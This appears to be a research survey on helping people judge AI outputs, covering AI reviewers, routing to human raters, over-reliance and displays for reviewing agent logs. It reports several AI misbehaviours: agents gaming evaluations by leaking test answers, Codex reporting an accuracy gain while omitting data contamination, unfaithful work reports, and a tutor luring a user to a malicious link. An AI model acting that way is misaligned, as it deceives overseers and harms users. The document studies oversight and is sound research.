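At ICML 2026, the organisers assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned language models and others to one that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found almost no difference in scores, confidence or acceptance rates (27.0% and 26.5%), although reviews were slightly longer under the permissive policy. That policy forbade asking a model for a paper's strengths or weaknesses. Compliance was poor, with 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban admitting that they had used a model anyway. The study therefore provides little evidence for or against critiques, but it shows that people can welcome AI help without changing their decisions on average.

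### Code review at OpenAI

In code review, researchers can at least see what people do after reading a comment. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a system that reviews every proposed code change within OpenAI. When the system leaves a comment, the programmer changes the code 52.7% of the time, and more than 80% of the reactions to comments are positive.

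CriticGPT had access to only short pieces of code, but this reviewer can search the whole codebase and run programs. These abilities helped it catch more serious problems and raise fewer false alarms. A critic of novels would similarly need the whole manuscript, because it couldn't detect from chapter 20 alone that a character who died earlier has returned.

Trębacz and colleagues chose to let the reviewer miss some problems so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because people stop using a tool that wastes their time. They value a comment as

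P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment on a manuscript saves the rater 30 minutes of searching, checking any comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm causes another 20 minutes of confusion. A comment that is right 80% of the time then saves 15 minutes on average, while one that is right 40% of the time wastes 5. With these numbers, comments are worth showing only if they are right more than half the time.

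Checking can take more effort than it seems. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) described dismissing comments on her own code and discovering only after an hour's work that they were right. A rater checking a claim about someone else's novel would probably give up sooner.

Help that people don't need can still slow them down if they feel obliged to check it. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial of a tool that suggests code in response to reviewers' comments. Reviews took longer when reviewers saw the suggestions, because they felt responsible for checking those too. Collapsing the suggestions, so that reviewers could open them if they wanted, removed the delay.

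Other AI reviewers have had less success than OpenAI's. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) examined public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that programmers acted on 60% of valid human comments, but on only 0.9% to 19.2% of valid AI comments, depending on the tool. They acted more often on comments attached to a specific piece of code than on general ones. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), which covers 300 projects, found that programmers adopted 16.6% of the code that AI reviewers suggested, significantly less than for human suggestions. These studies covered different tools and counted different things, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much better OpenAI's system is, but the usefulness of critiques evidently depends a great deal on which reviewer writes them.

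A programmer may make a small change just to settle the matter, so acting on a comment doesn't prove that the comment was right. The best evidence that decisions improved is that OpenAI has seen fewer code changes that later need a bug fix. But Trębacz and colleagues give no figure for this and had no control group, and programmers' tools were improving in other ways at the same time.

Trębacz also said that people had begun to rely on the reviewer as proof that code was safe, which is a form of over-reliance. The same model writes much of the code and reviews it, so it could learn to write code that gets past its own checks. By OpenAI's practical measures, the reviewer was about as effective on AI-written code as on human-written code, though programmers acted on somewhat fewer of its comments on AI-written code (46% against 53%). In preference comparisons, a model that critiques its own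 outputs could likewise learn to write outputs that get past its critiques.

### The three aids on two manuscripts

Manuscript A has a decent plot and excellent prose, while B has a better plot and plain prose. The table compares the aids, assuming the rater checks eight comments on each manuscript at five minutes a comment.

| | Summaries | Claim lists | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material per manuscript | 2,500 words | About 430 claims made from the summary | 8 comments with chapter references |
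| Reveals | Plot, characters and how events connect | Single events and facts, and where the two books overlap | Contradictions, loose ends and other faults the rater can look up |
| Hides | Most of the prose and pacing | The same, plus how events connect | Strengths, and faults spread across the book |
| Rater's time per pair | 20 minutes | About 22 minutes, plus time following links | 80 minutes |
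| Pairs in 108 hours | 324 | Up to about 295 | 81 |

Claim lists are of little use for comparing novels. Two novels written from the same brief may share a premise, but their scenes and characters will mostly differ, so few claims will match. A list made from plot summaries also contains no more of A's prose than the summaries do, so raters would probably still favour B. Claim lists work much better for two research reports on the same question, because the reports make claims about the same things and a rater can see at once where they disagree.

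A critique can direct the rater's attention back to the prose. If a comment says that B's dialogue is flat and cites a scene in chapter 12, the rater can read that scene and judge for themselves. But the critic may also complain that A's plot is thin, and a rater with eight comments on each book can't tell from them which faults matter more. The critic should therefore list strengths as well as weaknesses, as the AAAI-26 system did, and give a chapter reference for each. The rater also needs some kind of summary, since they can't learn what either book is about from comments alone.

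Suppose the developer adds four comments on each manuscript to the summaries, and the rater checks them all. A comparison then takes an hour of rater time, the same as having three raters use only the summaries. If the summaries are vague but fair, one rater picks A 56% of the time and a majority of three picks A 59% of the time, so the comments are worth the time only if they raise a single rater above 59%. With the slanted plot summaries, one rater picks A 12% of the time and a majority of three only 4%, so the hour is better spent on comments that lead one rater to read some of the prose.

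## Showing evidence or showing the AI's verdict

A rater who reads eight complaints about a manuscript can guess what the critic thinks of it. A developer can reveal less of the AI's opinion by showing a few passages without comment, or more by telling the rater which output is better. The developer also has to decide which pairs need a human rater. This is called routing, and it means sending each item to an AI judge or a person, whichever is likely to do better. Most evidence on both decisions comes from questions with right answers, because these let researchers count how often AI help misleads people.

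### Routing by the AI's confidence

To study fact-checking, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters checked each sentence, and the majority decided whether it counted as accurate. People from an online pool, not selected for fact-checking skill, then judged the same sentences.

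The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and used the most common verdict. They measured the AI's confidence as the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict, and this confidence matched its accuracy fairly well.

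The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for one unaided person and 80.6% for a majority vote of the people who judged each sentence. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the majority vote for those 280 sentences and the AI's answer for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

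The gain from routing depends on how many items go to people and how much better people are on them:

gain = share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those items)

Here the gain is 14.6% × 10.8 points, or about 1.6 points. People who are worse than the AI overall can therefore still improve the result, as long as the AI's confidence can be used to identify items on which they are better. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain on new sentences would probably be a little smaller.

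### Ten ways to show the AI's work

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about, where it did worse than they did. They compared ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked unaided, eight saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, and one saw a debate, which consisted of two full outputs with arguments for opposite verdicts.

In the table, "evidence" means quotations from web pages, which always came with the search results. "Reasoning" means the AI's account of what the quotations imply about each claim. The table compares each aided group with the unaided group on the 280 sentences. A group over-relied on the AI if it was significantly less accurate than the unaided group on sentences where the AI was wrong.

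| What raters saw | More accurate when the AI was right? | Less accurate when the AI was wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unaided) | – | – |
| Search results only | No | No |
| Evidence | Yes | No |
| Evidence and reasoning | Yes | Not significantly |
| Evidence, reasoning and confidence | Yes | Not significantly |
| Verdict only | Yes | Not significantly |
| Verdict and confidence | Yes | Yes |
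| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | No | No |

Evidence was the only display that significantly raised raters' overall accuracy, from 67.3% unaided to 73.3%. When the AI was right, raters with evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% unaided. When the AI was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% unaided. With nine displays to compare, there is some chance that one would look this good by luck.

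Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts to the evidence made raters follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. Raters who saw all three were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but their overall accuracy was 69.8%, which implies that they were right only about 45% of the time when it was wrong.

Jain and colleagues measured under-reliance by how often raters were wrong when the AI was right. Under-reliance was worst when raters saw search results alone or the debate, and those raters did no better than unaided ones. They may have ignored the help, since the debate had twice as much text as the next longest display. The model also had no training in arguing both sides.

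Every aided group had read warnings that the AI's output could be misleading, so warnings alone did not prevent over-reliance. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments. In two of them, warnings made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but in the third people still followed it while they were getting AI help. Jain and colleagues also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy, but those who saw evidence, reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on the AI.

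None of the displays saved time. All of them slowed raters down, and search results alone slowed them most.

### How practice changed the results

To see what evidence could add to routing, Jain and colleagues tested that display again with more ratings per sentence. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 difficult sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's answers on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for routing to unaided people.

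However, the unaided ratings came from the first round of the study, and the new round was open to people who had already practised the task. A third round compared aided and unaided raters at the same time, with about 471 people in each group. A single unaided rater was right 82.7% of the time across all the sentences, up from 75.1%. The table shows overall accuracy when a majority vote decided the sentences the AI was unsure about.

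| Help for the human raters | Overall accuracy with routing |
|---|---|
| None | 90.3% |
| Evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

Showing evidence now added 0.2 points instead of 2.0, so practice may explain much of the earlier gain. Showing everything lowered one person's accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

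A developer who tests a display on new raters may get a result that no longer holds a few months later. The test needs an unaided group with the same amount of practice, and the developer should repeat it as the raters improve.

### Smaller gains on other tasks

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried similar methods on nine sets of questions covering expert knowledge, fact-checking, reading long stories and spotting deceptive behaviour by AI systems. The AI was GPT-5-mini, and more than 420 people answered the questions unaided.

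The researchers left one set out of the routing tests because the AI got almost everything in it right. On 952 test questions from the other eight sets, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, which is 0.4 points, or about four questions, better than the AI. The study was far too small to show that a gain of that size was real.

Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on 122 questions where the AI was least confident. In the first, raters saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. Majority-vote accuracy rose less, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

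Most of the improvement came from people accepting correct suggestions. When the AI's main answer was right, accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. When it was wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance, and raters in those cases adopted an AI suggestion 61% of the time. The suggestions also misled people on matters of taste, such as which cartoon caption was funniest.

The second kind of help split each question into about nine subtasks. The AI answered the ones it was confident about, left the rest to a person, and then combined the answers. On 16 questions about long stories, this raised the human majority's accuracy from 37.5% to 62.5%. But the AI had answered almost all the subtasks on these stories, so the person was mostly approving its work, and its accuracy without human help was also 62.5%.

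In the deception task, raters had to say whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. Most unaided raters were right on 9 of the 17 transcripts, but the subtask method got none right. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model produced ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. A model that splits "which novel is better?" into questions about plot, characters and setting could miss the main question in the same way.

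### Why the studies disagree

Routing did better in the DeepMind study mainly because people were more accurate than the AI on items where the AI's confidence was low. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the human majority was right on 35.2% of the low-confidence questions and the AI on 37.7%, so sending all of them to people would have lowered accuracy. The AI's confidence also didn't help identify wrong answers on the deception questions, because it was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

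The two studies had quite similar results when the task was the same. On the fact-checking questions that Xu and colleagues used, routing raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%, again a gain of 1.6 points, or only three questions out of 180. All the fact-checking questions that people got right and the AI got wrong were simple ones that a person could look up directly.

People may know things that an AI judge doesn't, but the developer may not be able to tell when. In the 2026 study of safety-related judgements by Shi and colleagues, the majority of unaided people was right and Claude Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the 3,957 items. A router that always sent these items to people and the rest to Sonnet would therefore have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. Across 260 combinations of datasets, models and confidence measures, however, the best routing rule for each combination averaged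 0.3 points below the better of the AI and the people. The models' errors overlapped more with each other than with people's errors, so a second AI judge is a poor substitute for a person.

A quotation gives people evidence to check, which a list of the AI's likely answers does not. Shi and colleagues put the AI's candidate answers in random order and hid its confidence, but raters still tended to choose the AI's top answer. On one dataset about deception, when the AI's top answer was wrong and another listed answer was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time.

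A verdict can still help if people can check it easily. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) tested an assistant for courts that decide debt cases where the defendant hasn't responded. Each case file has about 55 pages, and a reviewer has to check seven legal requirements, such as whether the file includes proof that the defendant agreed to the debt. The assistant said whether each requirement was met and highlighted the supporting quotations or tables in the original documents. In a trial with 66 law students, those who used the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster.

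This seems to conflict with the DeepMind result, in which showing verdicts with evidence caused over-reliance. But Jain and colleagues measured that over-reliance on sentences the AI was unsure about, where its verdict was wrong about 40% of the time. Also, a legal reviewer can often settle the question from the highlighted page, whereas a web quotation may be unreliable or omit something important.

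Worledge and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students either AI summaries of legal complaints or AI highlighting in the original text. Highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. A summary saves much more reading when the original is a novel, but this result is a reason to mark important passages in the manuscripts as well as summarise them.

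### Written reasons sway opinions more than facts

Choosing between novels is more like screening proposals for an innovation prize than like checking facts. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues ran an experiment with MIT Solve, which funds technology for social causes. The 228 screeners, 72 of them experts, decided which of 48 health proposals should go on to the next round. An on-screen timer allowed two and a half minutes for each proposal.

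Three of the five criteria were mostly factual, such as whether the proposal had reached the prototype stage. The other two called for an opinion, such as whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: with no verdict from GPT-4, with its verdicts alone, or with its verdicts and written reasons. All screeners could see the full application and an AI summary, so the experiment shows what a verdict adds to that material.

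The screeners accepted 68% of proposals when they saw no recommendation, 62% when they saw verdicts, and 57% when they saw verdicts with reasons. GPT-4 recommended accepting only 42%. The next table shows how often screeners accepted proposals that GPT-4 recommended rejecting.

| GPT-4's grounds for rejection | No recommendation | Verdict | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual criteria | 40.7% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
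| Matters of opinion | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |

The written reasons moved people about 12 points further towards GPT-4's view on matters of opinion, but made no significant difference on factual criteria. The effect was similar for experts and non-experts, so a developer may not avoid it by hiring professional editors to compare novels.

Lane and colleagues used ratings from outside judges to check whether screeners were right to agree with GPT-4. Screeners who saw only its verdicts chose better-rated proposals than those who saw no recommendations or those who also saw its reasons. The reasons therefore increased agreement with GPT-4 without improving the choices. This was a supplementary analysis, and other judges might have rated the proposals differently.

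A written reason is persuasive partly because it looks like an account of how the AI reached its verdict. Lane and colleagues point out that the model generates the reason and the verdict in the same way, as plausible text. If a rater reads that manuscript B has "a more satisfying emotional arc", they can't easily tell whether this is true, and they may start to remember the summary that way.

### Choosing before seeing the AI's view

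Several of Lane and colleagues' screeners suggested that people should form an opinion before seeing the AI's recommendation. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this order with made-up criminal cases. In the first experiment, 150 people read witness statements in three cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. Half saw the supposed AI assessment before judging, and the other half judged first. The assessment was right in two cases and contradicted the witnesses in the third.

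| Result | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement right when the AI was wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Own judgement right in both cases when the AI was right | 35.1% | 63.2% |

Judging first protected people from a bad assessment but also kept them from benefiting from a good one. The second row has lower figures for people who judged first partly because it counts only those who got two cases right. If the cases were independent, 35.1% would correspond to about 59% per case.

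The people who judged first then saw the AI's assessment and could revise their answer. In the case where the AI was wrong, only 43.2% were still right after this step. In the other group, 34.2% were right when they responded to the AI's assessment, but the difference was not statistically significant. Making people commit to an answer first therefore did little to protect correct answers once people could change them.

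Only 25 of the 150 people fully adopted the AI's wrong assessment. 58 gave the right answer, so the other 67 answered "medium". A wrong verdict can do harm just by making people unsure. In preference comparisons, this would make choices both more random and more likely to go to the option the AI favoured.

A second experiment with 260 people used nine cases with clearer evidence, but a wrong AI assessment still had some effect. When the witnesses suggested innocence but the AI suggested guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, while those who had already seen it put it at 28.

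For the two manuscripts, the rater could read both summaries and choose one before seeing the AI's verdict. If the verdict differs, the rater could take five minutes to check a few passages and choose again. At 25 minutes a pair, the 108-hour budget would cover 259 pairs instead of 324. A developer who wants the rater's own preference would keep the first choice. Storing both choices would also show how often the verdict changes raters' minds, and in which direction.

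Judging first is harder when the material is long. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, an essay on AI judges, warns that people grade inconsistently and lose interest when they must apply complex criteria to long answers without support. But when people instead correct the AI's grades, as is common, they tend to rubber-stamp them. If the developer then uses those corrections to improve the AI judge, the judge's own bias is fed back into it. Descriptive summaries may be a reasonable compromise, because they give the rater some support without revealing which manuscript the AI prefers.

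### What carries over to preferences

Jain and colleagues describe preferences as a category in which people are by definition more accurate than AI. This makes over-reliance harder to measure. When an AI picks the first of two manuscripts as better, its verdict is wrong for a particular rater only if that rater would have chosen the second after reading both carefully. Without preferences from full readings, a researcher can see that a verdict changed someone's choice but can't tell whether it misled them or helped them notice something they had missed.

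Routing can still work if the developer treats agreement with people as the standard. In *Trust or Escalate* (2024), the developer chooses a level of agreement, such as 80%. The AI judge decides a pair of outputs only when it is confident enough to meet that level, and the other pairs go to stronger AI judges. On one set of chatbot comparisons, the method decided almost 80% of the pairs while keeping agreement with people above 80%.

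This depends on the judge being less confident when people would disagree with it, which may not be true for fiction. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested AI judges on prose with no reference answer and found that they all performed close to chance but were still confident. If a developer routed pairs of novels by confidence, a judge like this would decide most of the pairs itself and get many wrong. The reward model would learn the AI's taste on those pairs, with no human choices to contradict it. Sending people a random sample of the pairs the judge is confident about would at least reveal the problem.

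An AI verdict probably also sways raters when there is no right answer, since its influence doesn't depend on there being one, and Lane and colleagues found that written reasons had more influence on matters of opinion than on matters of fact. The choice formula gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. In the DeepMind study, showing a wrong verdict with evidence and reasoning lowered the log-odds of a right answer (the quantity that σ turns into a probability) by 0.77. In the manuscript example, one full reader picks A 73% of the time, which is log-odds of 1. If an AI verdict for B had the same effect, the log-odds would fall to 0.23 and the rater would pick A 56% of the time. A majority of nine would pick A 64% of the time instead of 93%.

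The advantage of showing evidence rather than a verdict is less certain to carry over to long or complex outputs. Twelve passages can't settle whether a novel is good in the way that one quotation can settle how much vitamin C is in a strawberry. An AI that picks flattering passages from only one manuscript also implicitly gives a verdict, and the rater may trust the passages more than a stated verdict because they are the novelists' own words.

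The rater can reduce this risk by deciding what the AI should look for. The essay on AI judges similarly recommends that people identify the information that matters and the AI find it in the text. A rater who cares about endings could ask for every scene in each book that prepares for the last chapter. The AI could still miss a scene, but the rater would have decided what counted before seeing anything that favoured one manuscript.

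## Judging an AI agent's work from a summary of its steps

An AI agent's output is harder to judge than a manuscript because its quality depends on the steps the agent took, and mistakes in those steps may not show in the output. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to add only new customer reviews to a spreadsheet. It opened the existing reviews but never used them to filter out the old ones, so it added everything. Five people checked this run using its output and a list of progress steps, and none found the mistake.

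The rater therefore needs an account of the steps, but the full log may be much longer than the product. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used 100 real coding sessions whose logs averaged about 54,000 tokens, which would take nearly three hours to read at 250 words a minute. The longest log had 327,000 tokens, more than the two 90,000-word manuscripts combined.

Most of an agent's log is no use for checking the result. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) labelled every step in 96 runs by agents that use websites. The average run had 12 steps, and only three of them contained anything a person would need to verify the answer. The others were mainly page loading, abandoned searches and failed attempts.

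Developers usually rely on the agent's own report of its work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 real coding sessions averaging 61 actions each. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven, and a reader could recover only about a fifth of the log from them. Leaving out most actions is reasonable if most are overhead. Coverage was about the same whether or not a session later needed human correction, so a thin report is not a warning sign. Reports also resembled the agent's original plan more closely when its work departed further from that plan. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a report may misdescribe what the agent observed or what its files contain even when the task succeeds.

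### The ordinary log and three alternatives

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three studies at Microsoft Research to find a better display. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used AI agents before. The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser.

The first study used Magentic-UI's ordinary log, which shows the planned steps, each action and the reason for it, a summary of each group of actions, and screenshots. Participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent as it worked. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, participants and the agent were wrong on 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 searches for tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

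The mistakes were small but changed the result. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three of the participants in those runs noticed. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed two. Participants found the log wordy and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer.

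For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three shorter displays by hand:

- The **flowchart** showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The **citation** display explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- The **specification** display had a checklist of what the task required and a list of assumptions the agent had made.

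Participants judged finished runs and could open the full log with any display. Each display came with two wrong outputs and one right one.

| Display | Right about wrong outputs | Right about correct outputs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Participants caught more wrong outputs with the specification than with the flowchart, by six judgements out of 23. Each display had its own tasks, so part of this difference may be because some errors were easier to spot. Participants took over two minutes longer with the specification and went back to the full log more often, partly because they found it hard to connect the checklist with what the agent had done. That extra checking may be one reason they caught more errors.

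### How a reasonable process hides a wrong step

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". For example, a flowchart of an agent's run on an aquarium task might have a box labelled "find the child's ticket price". That box belongs in the plan whether the agent found the price or guessed it, so a rater who judges the plan will approve both runs.

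A few spot checks can easily miss a mistake in an agent's work. Suppose an answer depends on twelve steps and the agent gets each one right 97% of the time. If mistakes are independent, about 31% of answers contain at least one wrong step, but a rater who checks one step at random will find it correct 97% of the time.

Diagrams help when the error is in the structure of the work. Wu and colleagues built Trace2Flow, which turns an agent's finished run into a graph. Users can open each step to see its input and output. Twenty people reviewed runs with and without the graph. They correctly judged whether the agent had done the task in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it.

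The graph's benefit varied with the kind of error. In one run, the agent swapped the destinations of two groups of news articles. Five of six people with the graph caught this, compared with one of six without it. In another, the agent accepted a fictional place on a job applicant's CV as a European location. The CV screening step looked normal in the graph, and three of six people with the graph caught the error, compared with two of six without it.

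People did best when they compared sources, such as the prompt and the output. They were right in 17 of the 23 sessions where they did this, but in only 1 of the 10 where they looked at the output alone. This may be because careful people are more likely to compare sources. Every run in the study contained an error, so the study couldn't test whether the graph led anyone to reject good work.

### The final interface

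In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the specification to the full log. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Participants could click on a requirement or assumption to go to the highlighted evidence in the log and screenshots.

Twelve new participants each judged four runs with this interface and four with the ordinary log. Half the outputs in each set were wrong. The table shows the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

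| Measure | Ordinary log | New interface | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all judgements | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when participants caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) when they caught an error | 3.5 | 4.2 | 0.37 | −0.41 to 1.23 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) when they missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

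Participants caught errors faster with the new interface, but apparently no more often. The published averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong outputs with each interface. Accuracy rose slightly, by two judgements out of 48, because participants no longer rejected correct outputs. Those who missed an error were much surer that the output was right when they used the new interface.

These results rest on very few judgements. The interval for the time saved on caught errors includes zero, and the interval for misplaced confidence barely excludes it. Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have made accuracy more similar between the displays.

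The checklist could still plausibly explain the confidence result. The researchers wrote it from the agent's account, so if the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the participant saw a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks encouraged false confidence. An automatic summary based on the agent's account without checking it would contain the same errors and probably others.

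### Interactive evidence and long runs

HANSEL shows the web pages that the answer depends on and leaves out most of the process. A language model picks the pages from the log, and the program reopens them as live pages with the agent's searches and filters still in place. If the agent looked for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit, the user can see the wrong location and change it on the page. Judged against Zhang and colleagues' own labels, the model found 86% of the relevant pages, and 80% of the pages it chose were relevant.

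Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong, and for each submitted the answer they believed was right. They used HANSEL for four and a standard display with source links for the other four. The full list of steps was available in both.

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for reviewing longer runs. It separates an agent's reasoning from its actions, charts how long each part took, and gives files and commands their own tabs. Eight people answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two runs, viewing one in AgentGUI and the other in an ordinary dashboard. The runs had lasted 19 to 40 minutes.

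| | Microsoft's final interface | HANSEL | AgentGUI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 14 | 8 |
| Time per judgement or question | 233 → 221 s | 168 → 130 s (correct submissions only) | 145 → 90 s |
| Accuracy | 73% → 77% | 75% → 82% | 80% → 93% |
| Accuracy when the agent was wrong | 54% → 54% | 61% → 68% | Not tested |

HANSEL's gain in accuracy was not statistically significant, and the 7-point difference on wrong answers amounts to two answers out of 28. Its users were also more confident (6.05 against 4.82 out of 7). Some of them mainly checked that the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were correct. HANSEL does make it obvious when an agent answers without finding support on any web page. When an agent answered a question about wheelchair-accessible bars from memory, HANSEL had no evidence page to show.

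AgentGUI's improvement in accuracy was statistically significant, though it was partly due to a score of only 50% with the ordinary dashboard. However, to answer the questions, people had to look things up, such as how the agent had spent its time, but didn't have to judge whether its work was any good.

Two AgentGUI runs show why that matters for preference comparisons. In both, the agent had to write a prompt to help a model answer medical questions. One agent put the answers to the practice questions into its prompt, which the task forbade, and the prompt scored 100% on practice questions but 42% on new ones. The other agent noticed it had done the same and rewrote its prompt, which then scored 40% on practice questions and 45% on new ones. A rater who saw only the practice scores would choose the run that broke the rules, even though its prompt did slightly worse on new questions.

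### Choices the agent didn't mention

Sun and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentMonBench, to test whether AI models can find consequential choices that an agent made without raising them with the user. It has three sets of 100 software engineering examples. For the first, the researchers deleted about five requirements from each project's description, and the model had to find behaviour in the code that the description no longer covered. For the second, they changed five behaviours in each project in ways that its existing tests didn't detect. The third consists of real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The model had to identify the agent's decision that led to the objection and cite evidence for it.

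The test used eight models and no human raters. Given the raw logs of the real sessions, the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of cases. Grouping the log entries by the user request they served raised this to between 37% and 61%. Longer sessions were harder. For three of the models, the average with raw logs fell from 67% on the shortest third of sessions to 42% on the longest third.

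A model can fail even when it is shown the right part of the log. Sun and colleagues examined those three models' failures on real sessions and found that the relevant events had been in the model's input every time.

Models also raise false alarms. In a separate test, each model reviewed 50 sessions with a decision the user should have heard about and 50 without one. Using the grouped logs, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the sessions with such a decision and 84% of those without one. GLM-5.3 flagged 54% and 16%, respectively. If one session in ten contained such a decision, only about 27% of GLM-5.3's alerts and 11% of Luna's would be right. Raters should therefore treat a model's list of unreported choices as places to check.

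These choices can decide which output is better. In one of five case studies, OpenAI's coding agent Codex reported that extra training data had raised a classifier's accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. It didn't mention that 8 of the 80 added examples were altered copies of the data used to measure accuracy. When Sun and colleagues repeated the task with a review step based on their method, Codex found the overlap, told the user and kept the original classifier. Each case study had only one run with the review and one without.

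### A template for an agent summary

These findings suggest a summary with five parts. A model other than the agent should write it from the log, since training can reward an agent for hiding its mistakes.

1. **Requirements.** List what the user asked for, and mark each item as met, contradicted or not shown. Write the list from the prompt before looking at either run, so that both outputs face the same one.
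2. **Assumptions made.** State how the agent filled gaps in the request, and what else the user might have meant.
3. **Choices not reported.** Compare the log with the agent's own report, and list omitted decisions that could change the result or the user's opinion of it.
4. **Evidence for each result.** Link every claim to a file, a web page or the output of a command. The agent's statement that it did something doesn't count.
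5. **Looked for and not found.** Record failed searches and what the agent did instead. In the second Microsoft study, one participant preferred the specification because the other displays gave an impression of confidence that the agent's work didn't justify.

Suppose a shop asks two agents whether deliveries were faster in March than in February, and tells them to count every order and explain any change. The order spreadsheet, exported on 10 April, has 1,000 orders for each month, but 100 of the March orders have no delivery date.

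| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's report | Deliveries sped up from 4.0 days to 3.8, thanks to a new courier | Deliveries slowed from 4.0 days to at least 4.4, cause unknown |
| Requirements | Compare the months: met. Count every order: contradicted (step 9). Explain the change: not shown | Compare the months: met. Count every order: met (step 7). Explain the change: not shown |
| Assumptions made | Delivery time means calendar days from payment | The same, and orders with no delivery date had not arrived by 10 April |
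| Choices not reported | Deleted the 100 orders with no delivery date (step 9) | None found |
| Evidence for each result | Both averages: calculation in step 14. New courier: none | Both averages: calculation in step 11 |
| Looked for and not found | Any record of couriers (step 12) | Any record of couriers (step 10) |

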